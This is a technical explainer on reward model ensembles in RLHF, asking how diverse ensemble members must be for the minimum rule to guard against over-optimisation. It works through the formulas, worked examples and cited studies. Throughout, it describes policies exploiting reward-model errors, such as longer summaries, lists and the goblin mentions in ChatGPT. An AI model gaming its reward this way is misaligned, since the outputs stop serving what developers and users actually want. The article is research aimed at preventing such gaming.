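# Reward Model Ensembles for Worst-Case Optimisation: How Diverse They Must Be, and Whether Random Seeds Make Them So

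## Reward models, over-optimisation and the idea of using several

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of an AI system. Developers train it on judgements from people or another AI, then use its scores in place of those judges, because training a large language model takes far more judgements than people could give. The scores only approximate the true reward, which is what the developers want. A system that optimises the scores hard enough will produce outputs with high scores but low true reward. One proposed defence is an ensemble, a set of several reward models, so that a mistake in one can show up as a disagreement with the others. The most cautious version, the minimum rule, gives each output the lowest score it gets from any of the models.

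*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the dominant way to adapt language models to what users want. In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model to human preferences. They then train a second model, the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is usually a pile of comparisons. For Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, paid labellers read posts from the website Reddit and picked the better of two summaries, and the published dataset holds 64,832 such choices. A choice between two outputs is not yet a score for either. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 which assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that choices are a noisy reflection of it. The textbook *Reinforcement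 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from strengths p(A) and p(B) and sets the chance that a judge picks A at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose one summary scores 2.0 and another 1.0, a gap of 1. The formula gives the first a 73% chance of being preferred. A gap of 3 would make it 95%, and a gap of zero 50%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

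Training adjusts the network so that its scores better predict the recorded choices. For each choice, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to that choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picked the higher-scoring summary and 1.31 if the judge picked the other. The training algorithm changes the network's weights to reduce the average loss. The network is normally a language model that has already learned from a large body of text (pretraining). Developers replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small new one, the scalar head, that outputs a single number. Training this modified model on comparisons is a form of fine-tuning.

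The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no probability, so the comparisons don't determine the zero point for each prompt. This is harmless with one reward model, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that with several models, the lowest or middle score is meaningless if each model has its own zero. They add a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

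On fresh comparisons of Reddit summaries, the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained for their ensembles picked the summary humans preferred between 66% and 71% of the time, depending on model size. A larger model that they kept for evaluation reached 79.5%. Much of the shortfall is disagreement among people, since Stiennon's researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of pairs, but some of it is error in the models. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits. When the edit also made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, while one of Stiennon's reward models gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time. The model was biased towards longer summaries, and a policy can exploit such a bias.

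### Optimising a policy against the scores

In reinforcement learning the policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts the policy a little towards whatever scored well. Developers rarely use the bare score. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the policy they started with:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

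Here x is the prompt, y the output, π the current policy, π₀ the starting one, and β the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.01, an output that the current policy is 100 times as likely to write as the starting policy loses 0.046 points. The logarithm, averaged over the current policy's outputs, is the KL divergence between the two policies, the usual measure of how far optimisation has gone. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its outputs near those on which the reward model trained.

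Best-of-n does without training the policy at all. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Larger n means harder optimisation, and a short calculation puts it on the KL scale. Line up everything the policy might write in order of score, and let u be the probability that a random output falls at or below a given place in the line. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the outputs that best-of-n selects:

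KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so the result is in nats. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, went up to n = 12,500. The logarithm of 12,500 is 9.43 and the fraction is very nearly 1, so the result is about 8.4 nats. One more nat would take about 34,000 answers per prompt. Their runs at 12,500 already used about 700 hours of A100 processor time for 1,000 prompts.

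*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. If a policy has just two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can at most make the better one certain, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when the policy hardly ever produces the same output twice. Beirami and colleagues require the probability of the most likely output, multiplied by n squared, to be far below 1. At n = 12,500, that probability must be well under one in 150 million, which long answers should satisfy but very short ones may not.

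### Over-optimisation

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins more often in its answers. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175%, according to company figures in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. An optional writing style named "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, because a reward signal used to train that style had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company withdrew the style, removed the signal and filtered creature words from its training data. This was a harmless and easily spotted case of reward hacking, in which a model scores higher because of an error in the reward.

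Over-optimisation occurs when such errors accumulate, so that the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and had labellers compare the policies' summaries with ones written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation the labellers liked them less and less, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preference.

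Human judges are expensive, and a curve of this kind needs a great many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). This evaluator model, which they call the gold model, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimised policies against the small ones, and read off the large one's score as the true reward. For best-of-n the true reward followed a simple curve,

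R = d · (α − β·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model (this β has nothing to do with the penalty weight). The curve climbs, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. They chose its shape from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted a run up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to the policy leaving the range of outputs on which the reward model was trained. For example, longer answers may really be better throughout the training comparisons, and a reward model that has learned to favour length will keep rewarding it after it has stopped helping. On this account, the damaging errors are on outputs unlike the training data, which an ordinary accuracy test does not cover. Ordinary noise does not explain the fall. If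 a score is the true reward plus random error of the same variance, both normally distributed, then choosing high scorers still raises the true reward, though by only half as much as the scores suggest.

The KL penalty does little about those errors. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, it acted like early stopping. At a given divergence, the policy had the same true reward with or without the penalty, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. The penalty also discourages changes that would be real improvements.

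More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the design with an evaluator model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-n up to 8,192. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak true reward grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of that number, which rises from 2.5 to 3.6 over this 500-fold increase. Their theory also limits the gain that a given number of comparisons can support, whatever method turns them into scores. This limit is derived for a simplified model in which the rewards of different answers are independent. If a similar limit holds in practice, several reward models trained on one dataset cannot supply information that the dataset lacks, but they could still prevent the true reward from falling after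 its peak.

The evaluator model is also a reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another, so results might not carry over to human judges. The curves would not show errors that the evaluator shares with the small models, or mistakes that people make when they give the labels.

### Several reward models instead of one

The modern form of the method has used ensembles from the start. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, then put their scores on a common scale and averaged them. Averaging is an aggregation rule, a formula that combines the members' scores into a single score. Other rules take the median or the minimum. Coste and colleagues gave all five members of their ensembles the same data and settings and changed only the random seed, the number a computer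 starts from when it generates random choices. This takes little compute compared with building a larger reward model, since every member starts from the same pretrained model.

The effect of a random seed depends on the stage of training at which it is used. A fine-tuning seed fixes the starting weights of the new scalar head and the order of the comparisons, while everything else starts out identical. In BERT, an earlier language model, the new layer had 2,048 randomly initialised weights out of 340 million, according to Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. That layer sorted text into two classes, but the principle is the same. A pretraining seed fixes the starting value of every weight in the language model, before any reward training. It also fixes the sample of text in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, and the order of the training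 data in those of Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. Varying the pretraining seed means pretraining the language model again from the beginning, which takes far more computation.

The argument for training several reward models is that the data underspecify them. A finite set of comparisons is compatible with many scoring functions, which agree on outputs like those in the data but may differ widely on others. One training run yields one of these functions, more or less by chance. If other runs yield different functions, they may make different errors on unusual outputs. Suppose an off-topic answer deserves a score of 0 and three models give it 2.5, 0.2 and −0.3. A policy trained on the first model alone would learn to write such answers. Training it on the median or minimum of the three scores would remove most of that incentive.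 But if the three scores are 2.5, 2.3 and 2.6, no aggregation rule will recover the zero, and the close agreement will make the wrong scores look reliable.

Members that differ only in their fine-tuning seed share the same pretrained weights, the same comparisons and any mistakes the judges made in those comparisons, all of which could produce the second pattern. A new pretraining seed changes only the weights. If the judges favoured long answers, for example, every member would still be trained on comparisons that favour them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier experiments that using different seeds or models does not guarantee different errors on the outputs that optimisation eventually produces. The value of an ensemble therefore depends on whether reward models trained in nearly the same way make different mistakes on the unusual, high-scoring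 outputs that a policy learns to produce when optimised against them.

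## The minimum rule and what it guarantees

Suppose an ensemble has k members, and member i gives output y to prompt x the score rᵢ(x, y). The minimum rule keeps only the lowest of the k scores:

m(x, y) = min { r₁(x, y), …, rₖ(x, y) }

The policy then trains on m as it would on the score of a single reward model. The lowest score can come from a different member on each output, so a member that misjudges one kind of answer can still limit the score of another kind. The rule has no strength setting to tune, which Coste and colleagues consider a major advantage.

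### Other ways to combine the scores

A second objective is also called worst case. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, average each member's scores over everything the policy writes, then take the lowest average. The per-output minimum m is always at least as cautious as this. On every output, m is at or below each member's score, so its average is at or below each member's average.

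Whether the minimum is taken for each output or over the members' average scores can decide what the policy learns. For example, outputs A and B are both worthless, with a true reward of 0, but one member scores A at 4 and B at 0, and another does the reverse. A policy that writes each half the time averages 2 with both members, so its lowest average is 2. A policy that always writes a decent answer, which both members score at 1, has a lowest average of only 1. Under the per-output minimum, A and B each get 0, so the decent answer scores higher.

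The remaining rules also work on one output at a time. The mean rule averages the k scores, and the median rule takes the middle score. Two more rules subtract a penalty from the mean when the scores disagree. Coste and colleagues subtract λ times the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

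Here is how the five rules treat three possible outputs, with λ at 0.5:

| Output | True reward | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Mean − standard deviation | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1 | 1.1, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.8 |
| Fools one member | 0 | 6.0, 0.1, −0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | −0.83 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Fools all three | −1 | 2.0, 1.8, 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 1.8 |

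A policy trained on the mean learns to write the second output, because one enormous score outweighs two accurate ones. The minimum ranks that output last. However, the minimum, the median and both penalised means all rank the third output first, although it is the worst. Without the third output, every rule except the mean would rank the good answer first.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula:

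−c · log( average of e^(−r/c) over the members )

The derivation assumes an opponent who can shift weight towards the low-scoring members but incurs a penalty, scaled by c, for departing from equal weights. When c is very large, the weights stay equal and the result is the mean. As c approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score, which gives the minimum. For the second output in the table, the formula gives 1.63 at c = 10, 0.40 at c = 1 and −0.09 at c = 0.01.

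The variance penalty with λ = 1/(2c) approximates the same formula, and it is exact when the scores follow a normal distribution. The scores 6.0, 0.1 and −0.1 are far from normal. At c = 1 the approximation gives −2.0, which is far below any member's score, while the exact value is 0.40. The approximation is so low because the one very high score increases the variance, and therefore the penalty. The minimum would stay at −0.1 even if the 6.0 became 60.

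### A floor under the true reward

Let t(x, y) be the true reward. The guarantee assumes that, for every output a policy could write, at least one member (not necessarily the same one each time) does not overestimate the true reward. That member's score is at most t(x, y), and the minimum m(x, y) is at most that member's score, so m(x, y) ≤ t(x, y).

The inequality still holds after averaging over a policy's outputs. Let T(π) be the average true reward of policy π and M(π) its average minimum score. Then T(π) ≥ M(π) for every policy, so the average score a policy is trained on is a lower bound on its average true reward.

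Now let π̂ be the policy with the highest M, and let π be any rival. Two steps bound how much better the rival can be:

T(π) − T(π̂) ≤ T(π) − M(π̂) ≤ T(π) − M(π)

The first step replaces T(π̂) with its lower bound, M(π̂). The second holds because no policy has a higher M than π̂. The right-hand side is then the rival's gap between true reward and minimum score. If only the first two outputs in the table are available, a rival that always writes the good answer has a gap of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so π̂ must have a true reward of at least 0.8. If training stops short of the highest possible M, the bound grows by the shortfall. If developers subtract the same KL penalty from both T and M, the penalty cancels on the right, so the bound on the penalised loss is the same.

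A single reward model gives a weaker guarantee. The trained policy's loss against a rival is at most the amount by which the model underestimates the rival's outputs plus the amount by which it overestimates the trained policy's outputs. Optimisation increases the overestimate because it searches for outputs with high scores. Under the minimum rule, the overestimate drops out of the bound as long as at least one ensemble member scores each output at or below its true reward. Scoring errors on outputs the rival never writes then don't affect the bound.

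Coste and colleagues make a stronger claim, that optimisation will not result in over-optimisation if one member does not overestimate. The proof does not establish this. Suppose one answer has a true reward of 5 and a minimum score of 1, and another has a true reward of 3 and a minimum score of 2. The premise holds for both. A policy that moves from the first to the second raises its score and lowers its true reward, which is over-optimisation by the usual definition. The guarantee only limits how far the true reward can fall, in this case to no lower than 2.

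Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a similar lower bound when the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer. They draw a region around the weights that best fit the comparisons, large enough to contain the true weights with high probability, and choose the policy whose lowest average score over the region is highest. When the region contains the true weights, a policy's lowest average score cannot exceed its true average. The chosen policy's loss against a rival policy is then at most the uncertainty of the fit, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate, multiplied by a measure of how poorly the comparisons cover the rival's answers.

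They also construct a problem with four possible answers in which a policy that trusts the best fit loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are, while the cautious policy's loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. An ensemble of five neural networks has no such region around it, and nothing in its training ensures that at least one member scores a given output at or below its true reward.

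### When every member overestimates

If every member overestimates an output's reward, the minimum m exceeds the true reward t. The loss bound then grows by this excess, averaged over the trained policy's outputs. For the third output in the table, the minimum is 1.8 and the true reward is −1, so the excess is 2.8.

An output of this kind can become common after training even if it was extremely rare before. Suppose the starting policy writes it once in a million answers and otherwise writes the good answer. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight β gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(m/β). At β = 0.1, the bad output rises to about 2% of answers. At β = 0.05, it reaches 99.8%, and the average true reward falls from 1 to almost −1. A test on the starting policy's outputs would probably have missed the problem.

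Independent errors do not guarantee the premise either. If each of five members is as likely to score too high as too low, all five will score too high on one output in 32. Many of these overestimates will be small, but optimising the policy favours outputs with large ones, which are more common when the members share errors.

### The minimum as a penalised mean

The minimum behaves on average like the mean with a penalty for disagreement, and the size of the penalty depends on the number of members. Suppose the scores on an output are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, computes the expected distance between the highest and lowest of n such draws, which is 2.326σ for five draws and 5.015σ for 100. The distribution is symmetric, so half of that distance lies below the mean:

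expected minimum of 5 ≈ μ − 1.16σ

expected minimum of 100 ≈ μ − 2.51σ

The same calculation gives a penalty of 0.56σ for two members, 0.85σ for three and 1.54σ for ten. Going from 5 members to 100 roughly doubles the penalty. As independent members are added, the mean of their scores converges to μ, but the minimum keeps falling.

For other error distributions the penalty can be larger. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) shows that the expected minimum of k independent scores from any single distribution with finite variance is at most (k − 1)/√(2k − 1) standard deviations below the mean. This limit is 1.33 standard deviations for five members and 7.0 for 100. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019) shows that the lower of two scores always equals their mean minus their standard deviation, whatever the distribution.

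An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, measured the penalty for networks that estimate the long-run reward of an action. They trained ten networks on recorded movements of a simulated robot. The minimum fell much further below the mean on random actions than on actions like those in the recordings, and the size of the drop closely tracked the standard deviation of the estimates. Adding networks widened the difference in penalty between the two kinds of action. Reward model ensembles also need a heavier penalty on unfamiliar outputs, but this depends on the members disagreeing about those outputs.

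### What the caution costs

A penalty that is equal on every output does not change their ranking. The minimum alters the policy's choices only where the members disagree more about some outputs than about others, and there it can reject real improvements. Suppose an unusual answer has a mean score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a routine answer has a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and both means are correct. With three members, the expected minimum is 1.15 for the unusual answer and 0.92 for the routine one, so the better answer ranks higher. With five members, the figures are 0.84 and 0.88, and the routine answer ranks higher. With 100 members, the unusual answer's expected minimum falls to −0.51, well below the routine answer's.

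For this reason, Yan and colleagues argue against training on the worst case alone. They expect mediocre results everywhere, and they point out that success depends on how well the reward models represent the real uncertainty, which is hard to achieve for language models. Their objective is a weighted sum of the worst-case score and the score from one trusted model.

They still consider scores that are too low less harmful than scores that are too high. A prompt usually has several good answers, so a policy that misses one can find another, but a policy that pursues a wrong answer moves steadily away from all of them. In their comparison, training on the lowest of the members' scores beat training on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks. This supports erring towards low scores, but the highest score is a weak baseline. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the minimum with the mean, the median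 and the mean minus a standard deviation, and found the minimum worse overall.

A single faulty member that scores too low can also make the minimum unreliable. Suppose four members correctly score two answers 1 and 3, while a fifth scores them −5 and −6. The minimum takes the fifth member's scores, so it ranks the worse answer higher. If the fifth member gave every answer −5, the minimum would be constant and the policy would have nothing to learn from. A minimum of five tolerates four members that score too high but none that scores too low, whereas a median of five tolerates two faulty members, whether they score too high or too low.

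A member of this kind still satisfies the premise of the guarantee. A model that gives every output −100 never overestimates anything reasonable, so the floor holds. But the rival's gap for the good answer in the table is then about 101, and a guarantee that limits the loss only to that amount is worthless. A useful ensemble needs at least one low score on every bad output and no very low scores on good ones.

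### A common zero for every prompt

Because the members are trained on comparisons, adding a constant to all of one member's scores for a prompt does not change its training loss, but it can change which answer has the highest minimum score.

Suppose an ensemble scores two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. The first member scores A at 2 and B at 1, and the second scores A at 0 and B at 0.5. The minimum is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so B wins. Adding 5 to both of the second member's scores does not change the human choices it predicts, but the minimum becomes 2 for A and 1 for B, so A wins. The mean prefers A both times, because the added constant raises the means of both answers equally. The median and the two disagreement penalties have the same weakness as the minimum.

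Putting each member's scores on a common scale does not solve this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes the usual procedure, which subtracts a member's average score and divides by a measure of the spread of its scores. This removes only one constant per member, but each member has a separate constant for every prompt.

The penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues add during training fixes these constants. For a pair with score r⁺ for the preferred answer and r⁻ for the other, the loss to minimise is

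−log P(preferred answer wins) + η · (r⁺ + r⁻)²

where η is a small positive number. (Their paper prints the second term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would drive the scores away from zero; the purpose they state requires the version here.) A pair scored 7 and 5 pays a penalty of 144η. Scores of 1 and −1 predict the same choice and pay nothing. In the example above, the first member's scores would become 0.5 and −0.5 and the second's −0.25 and 0.25. The minimum is then −0.25 for A and −0.5 for B, whatever constants the members started with. The penalty acts only on training prompts, so on new prompts the common zero depends on how well the members generalise. Reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as whether a summary is factual, have no free constant and need no correction.

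Theoretical work usually subtracts a reference instead. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) subtracts the value of a reference policy, because comparisons only measure differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues subtract a reference set of features, and suggest using the most common one in the data.

The choice of reference can change the winner. If B is the reference in the example, A scores 1 with one member and −0.5 with the other, so the minimum rule selects B. If A is the reference, B scores −1 and 0.5, so the rule selects A. The reference scores zero with every member, so the minimum rule lets the policy depart from it only for an answer that every member prefers.

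### A minimum without reward models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. The policy gives each answer an implicit score of β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], up to a constant for each prompt. This is the same quantity that the KL penalty subtracts in reinforcement learning. DPO can over-optimise too. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, a method that applies the minimum to these implicit scores.

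PEPO splits the comparisons into L separate subsets and trains one policy on each. The training is slightly cautious. In the version analysed, an answer that won eight of ten comparisons counts as if it had won eight of twelve. To give the policies' implicit scores a common zero, PEPO subtracts from each policy's scores its average score on the answers to the same prompt in the other subsets. The final policy gives an answer a probability proportional to the lowest adjusted probability among the L policies. No network represents this final policy, so PEPO draws answers from one of the L policies and accepts or rejects them at random, with a higher chance of acceptance for answers that are likely under all of them. A faster approximation takes the minimum one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

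The proof has the same two steps as the guarantee above, but it derives the premise where the general argument assumes it. Barla and colleagues first show that with enough members, the ensemble's estimate of how far an answer beats the average answer in the data is, with high probability, never too high. They then bound the loss against any rival policy. Leaving out logarithmic and some smaller factors, the loss is at most

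√( C · e^(Rmax) · |X| · |A|² / N )

where N is the number of comparisons, |X| the number of prompts, |A| the number of possible answers and Rmax the largest possible reward. C measures how well the data cover the rival's answers. If the rival always gives an answer that makes up 10% of the data, C is 10; at 0.1% it is 1,000, and the same bound takes 100 times as many comparisons. For ordinary DPO the corresponding quantity is the worst C of any policy, including policies that nobody would want.

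The theorem covers only the tabular case, in which prompts and answers form finite lists and the method learns about each entry separately. The bound contains the square of the number of possible answers, so it is far too large to be informative for free text. The theorem also requires a large ensemble, with 27 members for a single prompt with ten possible answers and a 5% chance of failure. In the experiments, which used language models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, two or three members were enough to stop the decline that DPO showed over repeated passes through the data. On Llama-3-8B, the best PEPO policy beat the starting model in 76.1% of comparisons, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other methods designed to prevent over-optimisation.

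Adding members did not always help, because each one then learned from a smaller share of the data. Barla and colleagues conclude that L should be the smallest number that makes the estimates cautious enough. Their proof relies on each member learning from different comparisons, so that the members' errors from the labelling are independent. Members trained on the same comparisons with different seeds lack that independence, so the theorem does not apply to them.

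## Which kind of diversity the minimum rule needs

The guarantee behind the minimum rule holds only if, for every output a policy could write, at least one ensemble member does not overrate it. People usually say that such an ensemble must be diverse, but members can differ in their weights, their predictions on test data, their scores for new outputs, or their errors on the outputs that optimisation favours. Only the last kind of diversity protects a policy, and an ensemble can have the other three without it.

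### Four meanings of diversity

Any change of seed gives a reward model different weights, but models with different weights can still score every response the same. For example, swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, changes its list of weights but none of its outputs.

Different predictions on test data show that the members compute different things. Two reward models that each pick the preferred answer 70% of the time may agree on every comparison or on as few as 40%. But test comparisons resemble the training data, so predictions on them are weak evidence of how the members will score the unfamiliar outputs that an optimised policy produces. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size on the Reddit summaries. The standard deviation of their test accuracy was below one percentage point, but the same models gave clearly different scores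 to outputs that optimisation had selected.

Disagreement on new outputs comes closer to what the minimum rule needs. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the members' rankings of the policy's summaries agreed less during reinforcement learning than before it, so disagreement does rise on unfamiliar outputs. But disagreement measures how far the members' scores are from each other, which can be very different from how far they are from the correct score. Suppose three members score a worthless output at 2, 4 and 9. Despite their disagreement, the minimum is 2, so the output beats a decent answer that all three correctly score at 1.

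Those three errors also differ from one another, so "different errors" must be defined more precisely. On each bad output that optimisation could reach, at least one member's error must be zero, negative, or small enough that a better output still gets a higher minimum score.

Real ensembles can fail this test. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat policy on the mean score of five reward models with different pretraining seeds. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. By the end of training, about half of the policy's answers were lists. A summarisation policy trained in the same way doubled the length of its summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that all the members rewarded lists and longer summaries, in which case no member would give the low score that the minimum rule needs. They suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty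 well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that far from the training data all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Shared and member-specific error

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* puts the difference between disagreement and error into algebra. In its simplest case, the error of member i on an output is

eᵢ = c + uᵢ

where c is the shared error and uᵢ is the member-specific error. The uᵢ are independent of c and of each other. Let every member's error have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two members. In this model, ρ is also the fraction of the variance that comes from c. Averaging the scores of k members leaves c as it was and shrinks the rest:

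variance of the mean's error = σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The effective number of members in an ensemble is how many members with independent errors would be needed for their average to have the same variance. For k members whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ, this number is k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). Five members at ρ = 0.5 have an effective number of 1.67. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 it stays below two however large the ensemble is.

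Disagreement, measured as the variance of the members' scores on one output, averages σ² · (1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k. The shared error drops out because it moves all the scores together. For example, suppose two ensembles of five both have member-specific errors with a variance of 1, but only the second has a shared error, with a variance of 4. Average disagreement is 0.8 in both, but the variance of the error in the mean score is 0.2 in the first and 4.2 in the second.

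A policy that searches for high scores will find outputs with large errors. For best-of-n, the paper proves that the mean score of the selected answer exceeds its true reward by at most

√(2 · v · log n)

on average, where v is the variance of the mean's error. The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, and the formula leaves out any constant error that affects all answers to a prompt equally. The largest of n such errors is on average no bigger than this, and the selected answer's error cannot exceed the largest. The selected answer's true reward falls short of the best available answer's by at most twice the same amount.

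With σ = 1 and n = 100 answers, the bound is 3.03 for a single reward model. At ρ = 0.5, it falls to 2.35 for five members and 2.15 for infinitely many. Squaring the number of answers to 10,000 raises the bound for infinitely many members to 3.03, the same as for a single model with 100 answers.

The bound applies to answers drawn from a fixed policy. The paper extends it to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given the search history so far. According to the paper, repeated policy training can break this condition, because the policy moves towards outputs on which the scores are no longer calibrated.

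### A shared error leaves no trace in the scores

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that developers cannot find the members' shared errors from the scores alone. Each score is the true reward plus an error, tᵢ = t + eᵢ. If h is any quantity that varies between answers and averages zero, then adding it to the true reward and subtracting it from every member's error changes the shared error but leaves every score, and every statistic computed from the scores, the same.

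For example, suppose half of a policy's answers are lists, and every member scores lists at 1 and other answers at −1. Lists may really be better, or the format may make no difference and every member may have the same bias. The scores fit both explanations equally well, and training more members that agree with these would not help. To tell which is true, developers need either an outside judgement of quality or an assumption about how the errors behave.

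Logical contradictions can supply a little outside evidence. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied pairs of language models that judge whether claims are true. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and two models that both accept them share that error. Counting these cases gives a guaranteed lower limit on shared error without labels.

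However, there is no useful upper limit, because two models that accept only the false claim are as consistent as two that accept only the true one. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of what two models both accepted was false, but the contradictions could certify only 2–11%. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier on the models' internal activations to detect shared errors. It scored 0.82 on familiar datasets and 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This does not conflict with the proof, which concerns scores alone, and the classifier needed true labels for training.

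An outside judge helps only as far as it is accurate. If researchers measure the members' errors against a noisy evaluator model, its noise enters every member's measured error and looks exactly like a shared error. In a simulation for *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, the true variance of the mean's error was 0.625, and an evaluator with a noise variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.63. Combining two evaluators with independent noise brought the estimate back to 0.62. An evaluator with the same biases as the members would instead hide the shared error.

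### The mean against the minimum

The algebra so far concerns the mean. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* does not extend it to the minimum, but a short calculation does. Every member's score contains the same c, so

minimum score = t + c + min(u₁, …, uₖ)

The shared error passes through the minimum untouched, just as it passes through the mean. The two rules differ only in what they do with the member-specific errors. If those are normal, the lowest of five has 0.447 times the variance of one, while the average of five has 0.2 times. With σ = 1, the variance of the ensemble's error is therefore

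minimum of 5: ρ + 0.447 · (1 − ρ)

mean of 5: ρ + 0.2 · (1 − ρ)

| Error correlation ρ | Error variance, mean of 5 | Error variance, minimum of 5 | Effective members, mean | Effective members, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When the spread is the same on every output, the minimum lowers all scores by the same amount on average, which does not affect the ranking. But it is noisier than the mean because it discards four of the five scores. Adding members reduces this noise only slowly. The minimum of 100 independent members has a variance of about 0.18, slightly lower than that of the mean of five. If errors are normal and equally large on all outputs, the mean is the better rule at any correlation below 1.

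The result changes if members are usually accurate but occasionally make enormous mistakes. Suppose each member independently has a 1/x³ chance of overrating an output by more than x, for large x. A single member then overrates one output in 1,000 by more than 10. The mean of five overrates an output by that much if just one member overrates it by more than 50, which happens about once in 25,000 outputs. The minimum does so only if all five members overrate the same output by more than 10, which happens once in 10¹⁵ outputs.

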